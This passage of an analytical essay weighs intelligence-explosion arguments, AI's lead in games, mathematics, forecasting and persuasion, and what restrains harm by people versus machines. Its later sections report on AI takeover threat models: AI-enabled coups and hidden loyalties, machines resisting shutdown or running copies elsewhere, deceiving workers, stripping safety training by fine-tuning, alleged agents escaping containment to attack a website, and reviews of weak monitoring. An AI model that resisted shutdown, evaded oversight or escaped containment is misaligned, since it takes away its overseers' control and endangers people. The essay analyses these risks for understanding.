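*L* is the capacity of the human researchers working without AI. σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another, and at σ = 0 it can't at all. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, the limit is 0.1<sup>−2</sup>, or 100, times *L*.

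Suppose a project has ten equal tasks and 100 people, with ten people on each task. Each task takes a month, so the task times add up to ten months. Now suppose AI does nine of the tasks instantly and all 100 people move to the tenth. With ten times as many people, that task takes a tenth of a month, so the total task time falls by a factor of 100, from ten months to a tenth of a month. Removing nine tasks accounts for one factor of ten, and moving everyone to the remaining task accounts for the other.

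Compute has to be very plentiful to get near the limit. If the AI did the work of 100 times the human staff, research capacity would rise 55-fold. Progress would rise by less than capacity because some work would be duplicated. With λ at 0.8, even a full hundredfold increase in capacity would make progress only about 40 times as fast.

The limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. At 95% automation it is 400 times the original capacity, and at 99% it is 10,000 times. Tadepalli therefore finds that an explosion requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough, and AI to become efficient enough to supply the labor for the others. Automating more tasks without greater efficiency would leave less compute for each one.

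Tadepalli estimates how many doublings of progress come from one doubling of research effort, both for efficiency and for automating tasks. An intelligence explosion needs more than one in both cases. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Other researchers' central estimates range from 0.83, based on chess programs, to 1.89, based on language models. The return on automating tasks looks higher, at 3.45, but its range of 0.60 to 8.22 also includes values below one.

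Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. As the paper says, that figure isn't the probability of an explosion. It may also be too high, because the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If some past gains in efficiency came from running more experiments on more chips, extra researchers alone would achieve less than the estimate suggests.

### Are the returns high enough in practice?

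Genewein and colleagues think AI could more than offset the decline in research productivity that Bloom measured. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on them rises 2.5-fold, and better algorithms contribute a factor of three. It took decades to train 18 times as many human chip engineers, but at this pace a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months, or within hours if it moved chips from other work.

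This is a strong reply to the Moore's law figure, but AI research may use up its easy ideas faster than chipmaking did. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, which would be an 18-fold increase in less than three and a half years. Running more artificial researchers would also leave fewer chips for customers and experiments.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If that strength is comparable to Tadepalli's returns, his estimate corresponds to returns of only 0.1 to 0.2, well below the range of most published estimates. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

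Part of his evidence is that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, using ten times as many tokens brings only about 25% more experiments. But experiments also need chips, and the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality. AI that helped people choose better experiments could speed up research without increasing their number.

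Naam's second argument is about swarms, large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) finds that adding agents solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder problems. In the equation, this means λ is low. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding agents and compute brings more and more repetition and loss.

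One answer is that a swarm of 10,000 agents reportedly solved a hard problem by producing OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, though a single success doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents added. A better answer is that companies can also use greater efficiency to run larger models or let each one reason for longer. Those choices have diminishing returns too, but they may be less severe than those from adding copies.

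Naam also doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from such benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

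The comparison matters for Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI takes over research tasks, which uses the growth rate of METR's trend. A constant gap would have little effect on the estimate, but Naam reports that the gap is widening, so the real growth rate may be lower.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost every job, but argues that AI research is unusually easy to score. For example, a researcher can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model good only at this kind of research could build successors with broader abilities. Patel helped fund a study which found that better data explained more of the progress in training language models than better network designs did. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and artificial text, which is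 ordinary work for AI researchers. The researcher Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is finding a score that a model can't game. Patel's examples only partly answer this objection.

### Has AI sped up its own development?

The best direct evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

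Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons for caution about the exact figure, but weaker reasons to think there was no speedup, since METR also published a review that was less comfortable for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

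Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling can't show whether it compounds, because progress speeds up when AI first takes over a lot of research work, even if λ is smaller than β. In that case, growth would slow again later as the ideas got harder. A second doubling that took less time than the first, without a matching increase in compute or staff, would be much better evidence of an explosion.

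The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, according to Salvaggio, but METR estimated that the company's overall pace had only about doubled.

Forecasts differ accordingly. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 because AI that is good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Naam sees no evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming soon, but admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

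The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, takes neither side and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. In his introduction, he says he expects AI to soon become strongly superhuman in most or all respects, even without an intelligence explosion.

### Seven possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop progress between AGI and superintelligence, along with what might counter each:

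| Bottleneck | How it could stall progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies run out of good material to train larger models on | Data from simulations, practice and the models' own work, or methods that need less data |
| Money and natural resources | Investment, chips, energy and building sites can't keep up with demand | Income from AI, greater efficiency and large construction programs |
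| Limits of neural networks | The present approach can't reach AGI, even with added tools and training | New approaches, which AI short of AGI may help find |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out and experiments get larger | AI that needs fewer experiments and costs less to run |
| Human abstractions | Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones of their own | Learning from direct experience, or large groups of AI systems that achieve more together |
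| Evaluation | Nobody can quickly and safely score general intelligence above the human level | AI that writes tests and helps human judges, though this is only a partial answer |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead people to hold AI back | Commercial and political pressure, and rivalry between countries |

They don't know which of these would stop progress for years and which would only slow it. The cost of resources, for example, matters much more if progress depends on ever larger models than if it comes mainly from better algorithms.

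Several of the counters also depend on AI that is already good at research. If an obstacle stalled progress before such AI existed, that AI might never be built, and people would have to remove the obstacle themselves at a human pace, as they have done with earlier ones.

Evaluation may be the hardest of the seven, and it also affects the supply of data. A model that trains carelessly on its own output can get worse. Game-playing programs have avoided this because the rules determine which side won, so a program can learn from its better moves. In mathematics, a proof checker can similarly determine whether a proof is valid. Where no such check exists, a model can produce unlimited new material without learning which parts are good. Machines could therefore keep improving at mathematics and programming long after their progress slows in work that is harder to judge.

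## How far above people have machines already gone?

Machines have gone furthest past people in games and mathematics, where a program can check the result. In chess, which has the longest record, progress didn't slow as machines approached the human level. It should have slowed if something special happened at that level.

### Chess and Go

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the best machine and the best person were about equally strong, both rated roughly 2,800. The best chess engines have since gained about 800 points, or nearly 30 a year, while the highest human rating has risen by only 31 points since 1999.

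Chess handicaps measure the lead more concretely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, whose author admits to knowing nothing about chess, a one-pawn head start was once enough for the best people to beat the machine, but engines can now give away about 2.4 pawns. Engines are taking somewhat longer to reach a third pawn than they took to reach the first two. The handicap they can give also depends on the time limit. In fast games, a version of the engine Leela has beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight, which is worth about three pawns.

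The limit on how well chess can be played is far above the best people, but engines do seem to be getting close to it. Most experts think that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. If a perfect player drew 98 games out of 100 against an engine and won the other two, it would score 51%, and the standard formula would rate it only seven points higher than the engine. Engine championships now start games from openings that favor one side, because the engines would otherwise draw nearly all of them.

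In Go, machines passed people much faster. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, five months later. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated those two versions at 3,144 and 3,739. A later version that learned only by playing against itself reached 5,185. Based on these ratings, it would be expected to lose about one game in 4,000 to the version that beat Lee.

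Ratings from games between programs can exaggerate their lead over people. In 2018 the Go program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then one of the world's strongest players, after giving him a two-stone head start. Professionals used to guess that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. If they were right, machines were already at least halfway from the best human play to perfect play.

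A machine can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mainly by slowly surrounding a group of stones that KataGo failed to defend. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

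### Mathematics and physics in 2026

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about formulas that move every point in a space using only sums and products of the point's coordinates. The Jacobian measures how much such a formula stretches the space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the stretching is the same nonzero amount everywhere, another formula of the same kind can undo the move. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. A computer can check the counterexample just by confirming that the stretching is constant and that two different points land in the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A Digestion of the Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample*, noted that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the formula.

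In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional version of a ball's surface continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. John Milnor had found exceptions in seven dimensions in 1956, but the four-dimensional case had remained open. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has been proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

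Both results go beyond anything people had achieved in decades of trying. But people might still have found them eventually, and AI companies have more reason to announce successes than failures.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a less clear case. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician found a proof while working with Claude, and that others have independently verified it. Because a person took part, it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the machine. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also mentions a separate proof of a more general version, produced by people without AI and announced on the same day. If that proof is correct, people could also solve the problem without AI.

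Machines also produce more work than people. Genewein and colleagues mention one batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs. In another project, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted repairs.

In physics, the evidence shows machines matching experts at much lower cost. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions.

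The physics test can't show how far the model surpasses experts, because people had to be able to solve the problems to mark them. The low cost still matters. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, and at that rate a $3 calculation would cost less than 20 cents after two years.

ARC-AGI-3 has a similar ceiling. Players get small, unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's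 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

These scores show AI catching up with people very quickly at a task chosen because people found it easy and machines didn't. They don't show AI pulling ahead, since nobody can score above 100%. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute includes predictions meant to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes two of them. One is that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The other is the same claim about persuading people to act against their own interest.

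The forecasting site Metaculus runs the most careful test of the first prediction. In the spring 2026 round, 173 AI bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the team of professionals with a team of the ten best bots, usually taking the median of each team's forecasts.

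On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what actually happened. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. If the professionals said 50%, for example, the bots said about 41%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

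| Round | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots nearly caught up with the professionals within a year, but they haven't overtaken them. Individual professionals still did slightly better in the summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

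In the spring season of the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about 50 questions each season, people took the top two places and a bot came third. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. In September a bot won a seasonal cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Luck plays a large part over 50 questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares cup results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in the spring.

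A second test compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Months earlier, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had estimated that this would happen around November.

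The human forecasts in ForecastBench date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but these criticisms are fair. A system can look like an expert by copying the market, and Good Judgment also points out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen.

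*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked for copying by comparing ForecastBench's forecasters with the market prices they received. None of the 527 forecasters clearly beat the market price after a correction for the number of tests. The best AI system and the median superforecaster came closest. On those questions, parity between the two may mean only that neither could add much to the market price.

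Machines are clearly faster and cheaper than people. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI service for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The service read 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and estimated 7%. A second AI service estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. De Neufville says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

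This speed can be valuable even without better judgment. One company founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. It could look for mispriced bets across hundreds of markets every week, while a person might need hours for each one. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

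### Persuasion

The evidence on low-stakes persuasion goes against Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly. Either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding argued in a chat for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose Claude's suggested answer about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the human persuaders. Claude was also better at arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

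That is persuasion against a person's own interest, but the sums were small and people may not have cared about the questions. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not trained salespeople or swindlers. Nobody can ethically test whether an AI is better than a professional swindler at talking people out of their savings.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared political messages from 24 models in *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, a sign of a ceiling. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a later study of nearly 77,000 people, found that training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, though it also tended to make their claims less accurate. The ceiling in the first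 study was therefore at least partly a limit of the method, since single messages from larger models are only one way to persuade people.

### Open-ended research

Nobody has a simple score for research in which the researcher also chooses the question. In a September 2026 post under the name aisnakeoil, Narayanan mentions CRUX, a study in which his group tested whether AI agents could conduct open-ended research and found weaknesses in creativity, judgment and other areas. He adds that AI might overcome these weaknesses soon, and his argument doesn't depend on them.

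CRUX usefully balances the mathematical results, because someone else had already chosen the Jacobian and Poincaré conjectures as problems worth solving. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. Choosing a research question is a good example. However, the person who discovered AI's weakness at this expects that it might soon disappear, so it is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

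### A limit in the task or in the training?

The largest leads are in work where a machine can check answers quickly. Quick checks help with training, and they also let a machine make many failed attempts on the way to a correct answer. Suppose one attempt at a proof in 1,000 succeeds. If a machine makes 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99.995%, and a proof checker can pick it out. A machine that writes 10,000 business strategies may be just as likely to produce a good one, but somebody still has to find it, and choosing one at random leaves the chance of success at one in 1,000.

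Forecasting falls between these cases. Events show which forecasts were good, but only slowly and with a lot of luck involved. Developers can test a system on old questions instead, but its web searches may turn up articles written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that the tests behind claims of parity with superforecasters haven't been rigorous enough to rule out such leaks or chance.

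Narayanan and Kapoor would explain the near-tie in forecasting by a limit in the task, since both sides may be close to the best anyone can do. Some evidence for this comes from a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves and described by Astral Codex Ten, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for football games and 6% for film revenues. But games are unusually hard to predict because sports leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. On one standard measure of error, the best forecasters improve on guessing 50% by about three times as much on Metaculus questions as on sports.

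The Metaculus results also suggest that the tied teams hadn't reached the limit of what could be predicted. If both had extracted everything there was to know, they would have given nearly the same probabilities. But the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, while the bots often won by larger margins. Because the scores are logarithmic, averaging the two teams' probabilities would do better than the average of their scores wherever they disagreed. Judging from the spread of the spring scores, the gain would be only roughly 0.4 points, compared with the 20 points that separated the teams in 2025.

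A bigger gain would need better reasoning or information that both teams had missed. Sometimes such information exists. According to Williams, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. One unlikely result doesn't show that the forecast was bad, but some AI researchers expected much faster progress from evidence that was available to everyone. Bots also have faults that developers can fix. De Neufville says they can't always read web pages that people can, and are sometimes too confident.

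Astral Codex Ten tries to estimate how much better forecasting could get, on a scale where professional forecasters score 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Three rough comparisons, with past gains in forecasting and with chess, put the best possible AI at 56, 65 or 85. If a market dominated by very good human forecasters gave a 50% chance to something that later happened, those AIs would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. The author calls some of this "napkin math" and gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people.

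In forecasting, it seems most plausible that machines can do better than people, but only modestly. Limits in current training better explain the evidence on research and persuasion. Targeted training has already made models more persuasive, and nobody has identified a reason why human judgment in research should be the best possible.

A small lead in forecasting would be hard to detect. If scores varied as much as they did in the spring, Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to reduce its margin of error to one point. With 99 shared questions a round and three rounds a year, that would take more than four years, and the bots would keep changing during that time.

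## What limits the harm one person can do, and would the same limits hold a machine?

The argument from physics ends with the claim that a machine would be free of the restraints that hold a destructive person back. This claim needs its own evidence, because many of those restraints have little to do with intelligence, and a machine can be brilliant at mathematics without hurting anybody.

### What holds a violent person back

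The most obvious limits come from the body. A person can be in only one place at a time, gets tired, has to sleep and eventually dies. Death has stopped even dictators from carrying out their plans. In early 1953 the Soviet press accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders, and many historians think Stalin was preparing a new purge. He died on March 5, and within about a month his successors dropped the case.

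Most people also never come close to killing anyone. The United Nations counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or one for every 17,000 people. Fear of punishment explains some of this, but people also seem to find violence hard in itself. The most famous evidence for this is poor. The American military historian S. L. A. Marshall wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than a quarter of infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no sign that Marshall had collected the figures systematically. Another historian, Robert Engen, found no such reluctance in questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the war.

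An experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman and colleagues in 2012 is more convincing. Volunteers carried out pretend violence, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. They knew that it would hurt nobody, but their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress. The vessels narrowed more than when the volunteers watched someone else do it or made a similar but nonviolent movement. In *Violence* (2008), the sociologist Randall Collins studied photographs and recordings of real fights and concluded that most people in them are tense and frightened, and fight badly. Those who do serious damage usually find a way around the tension, for example by attacking from a distance. Technology probably weakens this restraint, since many weapons work from a distance.

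Someone who wants power has two more reasons not to kill everyone. They would die too, and they would have nobody left to rule. But not everyone who wants to do harm wants power. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres discusses people and groups who would apparently wipe out humanity if they could. Some expect a better world to follow this one, some think the planet would be healthier without people, some want to end all suffering by ending all life, and a few hate everyone. These cases show that the motive exists, but not how many of these people would act on it, because hardly any had the means and threats are easy to make.

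### The need for accomplices

Large-scale harm has nearly always required many helpers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180 residents, and it also relied on informers. Helpers sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

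People don't reliably refuse, though. In one of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. When two actors posing as participants refused first, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. When someone else gave the shocks and the volunteer did only a supporting task, 37 of 40 continued. Large organizations divide up their work in much the same way. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that received orders in 1942 to murder the Jews of Józefów, Poland. Its commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once.

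Even rare refusals can stop a plot that needs many people. Suppose it needs 100 helpers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody stops it is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. Suppose the plotter instead uses 100 copies of one AI model, and there is a 5% chance that the model's training makes it refuse. If all the copies behave alike, the plot has a 95% chance of going ahead. People influence one another too, as Milgram found, so the real chance with human helpers is probably well above 0.6%.

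In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state or the head of an AI company might seize power without the cooperation of many people. They worry about AI that obeys a leader instead of the law, secret loyalties built into a model, and a small group keeping the most capable systems to itself. They want developers to train AI not to help with coups, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access. AI trained this way would be able to refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers and officials can now. This could be even more reliable than human conscience, since every copy would refuse, but a hidden loyalty would also affect every copy.

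### A person with better tools

In a coup of this kind, a person still supplies the motive. Conventional AI can also let one person do more. Software that recognizes faces and transcribes phone calls could do much of the Stasi's work without having any plans of its own. The person giving the orders would still get tired, feel fear and eventually die, but would need far fewer helpers.

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers how dangerous such tools could become. It compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines, for example, that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy for anyone to make. Even if nearly everyone were decent, an "apocalyptic residual" of people would still be willing to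 use them, whatever the consequences for themselves.

The danger can grow without anyone becoming more violent. Suppose each person with the means to cause a catastrophe has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is then 0.01% if 1,000 people have the means, and 63% if ten million do.

Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone has drawn a black ball yet. Motive and money haven't always been enough to kill on a large scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained scientists and a belief in a coming apocalypse, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, far fewer than it could have. A general AI system might provide the practical skill that such a group lacks, but it could also help the people trying to stop them. Bostrom considers one remedy, surveillance thorough enough for the authorities to intervene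 before anyone acts, but that would give a government the kind of tool that worries Davidson and colleagues.

### Which restraints would hold a machine?

A general system that acted on its own aims would be a different problem, because its users' fear and empathy would no longer restrain it.

| Restraint on a person | Would it hold such a machine? |
|---|---|
| One body that gets tired | Mostly not, since copies can work in many places without sleep |
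| Death | Only partly, since people can switch off a computer but a copy may be running elsewhere |
| Fear, empathy and reluctance to kill | Only if training supplies something similar |
| Wish to survive | Possibly, since a machine that is switched off can't achieve its aims |
| Wish to rule over someone | Probably not, since it has no obvious reason to want subjects |
| Need for accomplices | Less, since copies can help one another |
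| Need for physical means | Yes, since it needs chips, electricity and some way to act on the world |

The need for physical means is probably the strongest of these restraints today. Chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers, and power stations need crews. A machine that killed the people who do this work would soon stop running. As long as robots can't replace them, even a hostile machine would have a reason to keep people alive and working, much as a tyrant does. But it could pay or deceive workers who didn't know what they were helping with. The restraint would disappear if robots could run the whole supply chain. Building those robots would take time, so this restraint may do more to delay the danger than to prevent it.

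A wish to survive could make a machine either safer or more dangerous. Threats work on people partly because people have something to lose, and threats might work on a machine that wanted to keep running for the same reason. But such a machine would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Training might supply a substitute for conscience, and developers already train models to refuse harmful requests and accept human oversight. But trained restraint can be far easier to remove than a person's reluctance to kill. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

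Training can also strengthen the wrong traits by accident, especially during reinforcement learning, when a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo's researchers want to use it to find the causes of misaligned traits, which are traits that conflict with the developers' intentions. They were still developing such measurements in December 2026, which suggests that nobody could yet rely on training to produce a conscience.

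### From a high ceiling to danger

The distance to the physical limits is very weak evidence of how likely any of this is. If physicists discovered that Landauer's minimum was a thousand times higher than they had thought, an H100 chip would still use about 100 times that minimum, and the danger from next year's models would be the same. Even if there were no upper bound, it wouldn't follow that anyone will build a very capable machine or that it will try to hurt people. Carlsmith's argument therefore needs six further premises.

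Lack of motive also limits harm. A surgeon could kill a patient on any working day and almost never does. People could probably wipe out bees but have good reasons to protect them, and they mostly just avoid jellyfish. For a powerful machine, trading with people or leaving them alone might similarly be easier than fighting them.

These comparisons are only partly reassuring. People who wanted land have driven many rainforest species to extinction without wishing them any harm. Bostrom and others argue that nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so a machine wouldn't have to hate people to come into conflict with them. The argument seems right for a machine with large, open-ended aims, but it is much less convincing for one whose only aim is to finish a small task and stop.

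But if a machine did come into conflict with people, it might win while still far below the physical limits. If Anyone Builds It argues that small intellectual advantages can compound extremely quickly. The engineer Frederick Lanchester's model of battle, published during the First World War, shows how an advantage can compound. In this model, each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies still shooting, so a side that falls slightly behind loses soldiers faster and falls further behind. If two armies of 1,000 fight to the end and one shoots 20% more effectively, it wins with about 400 soldiers left. Real armies usually retreat or surrender long before that, and the model fits actual battles only loosely. The two armies in this example also start out nearly equal, whereas a new machine might start with almost no resources of its own.

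In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the state says that in July hundreds of agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and an attack on a website is far less serious than a catastrophe. If they are accurate, though, agents whose abilities are far below any physical limit have already acted against other people's interests, before they were capable enough to do so on a large scale.

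### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reached a similar conclusion about current models, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. The year before, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible." The 2026 report argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior would very likely have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

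Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these arguments for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

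The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Causing a catastrophe takes different abilities from finding a proof, so models can be limited in their capacity for harm even in a year when AI disproved famous conjectures. A model might have to pursue a hidden plan for weeks, acquire resources and recover from mistakes without anyone noticing, and it would have no proof checker to confirm each step.

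So the harm that the models METR reviewed could do was limited by their capability, which developers are working hard to increase. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities useful in AI research were also getting harder to measure. If so, limited capability may stop being a good reason to think the risk is low, and it is the main one, before anyone can tell.

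### Limits set on purpose

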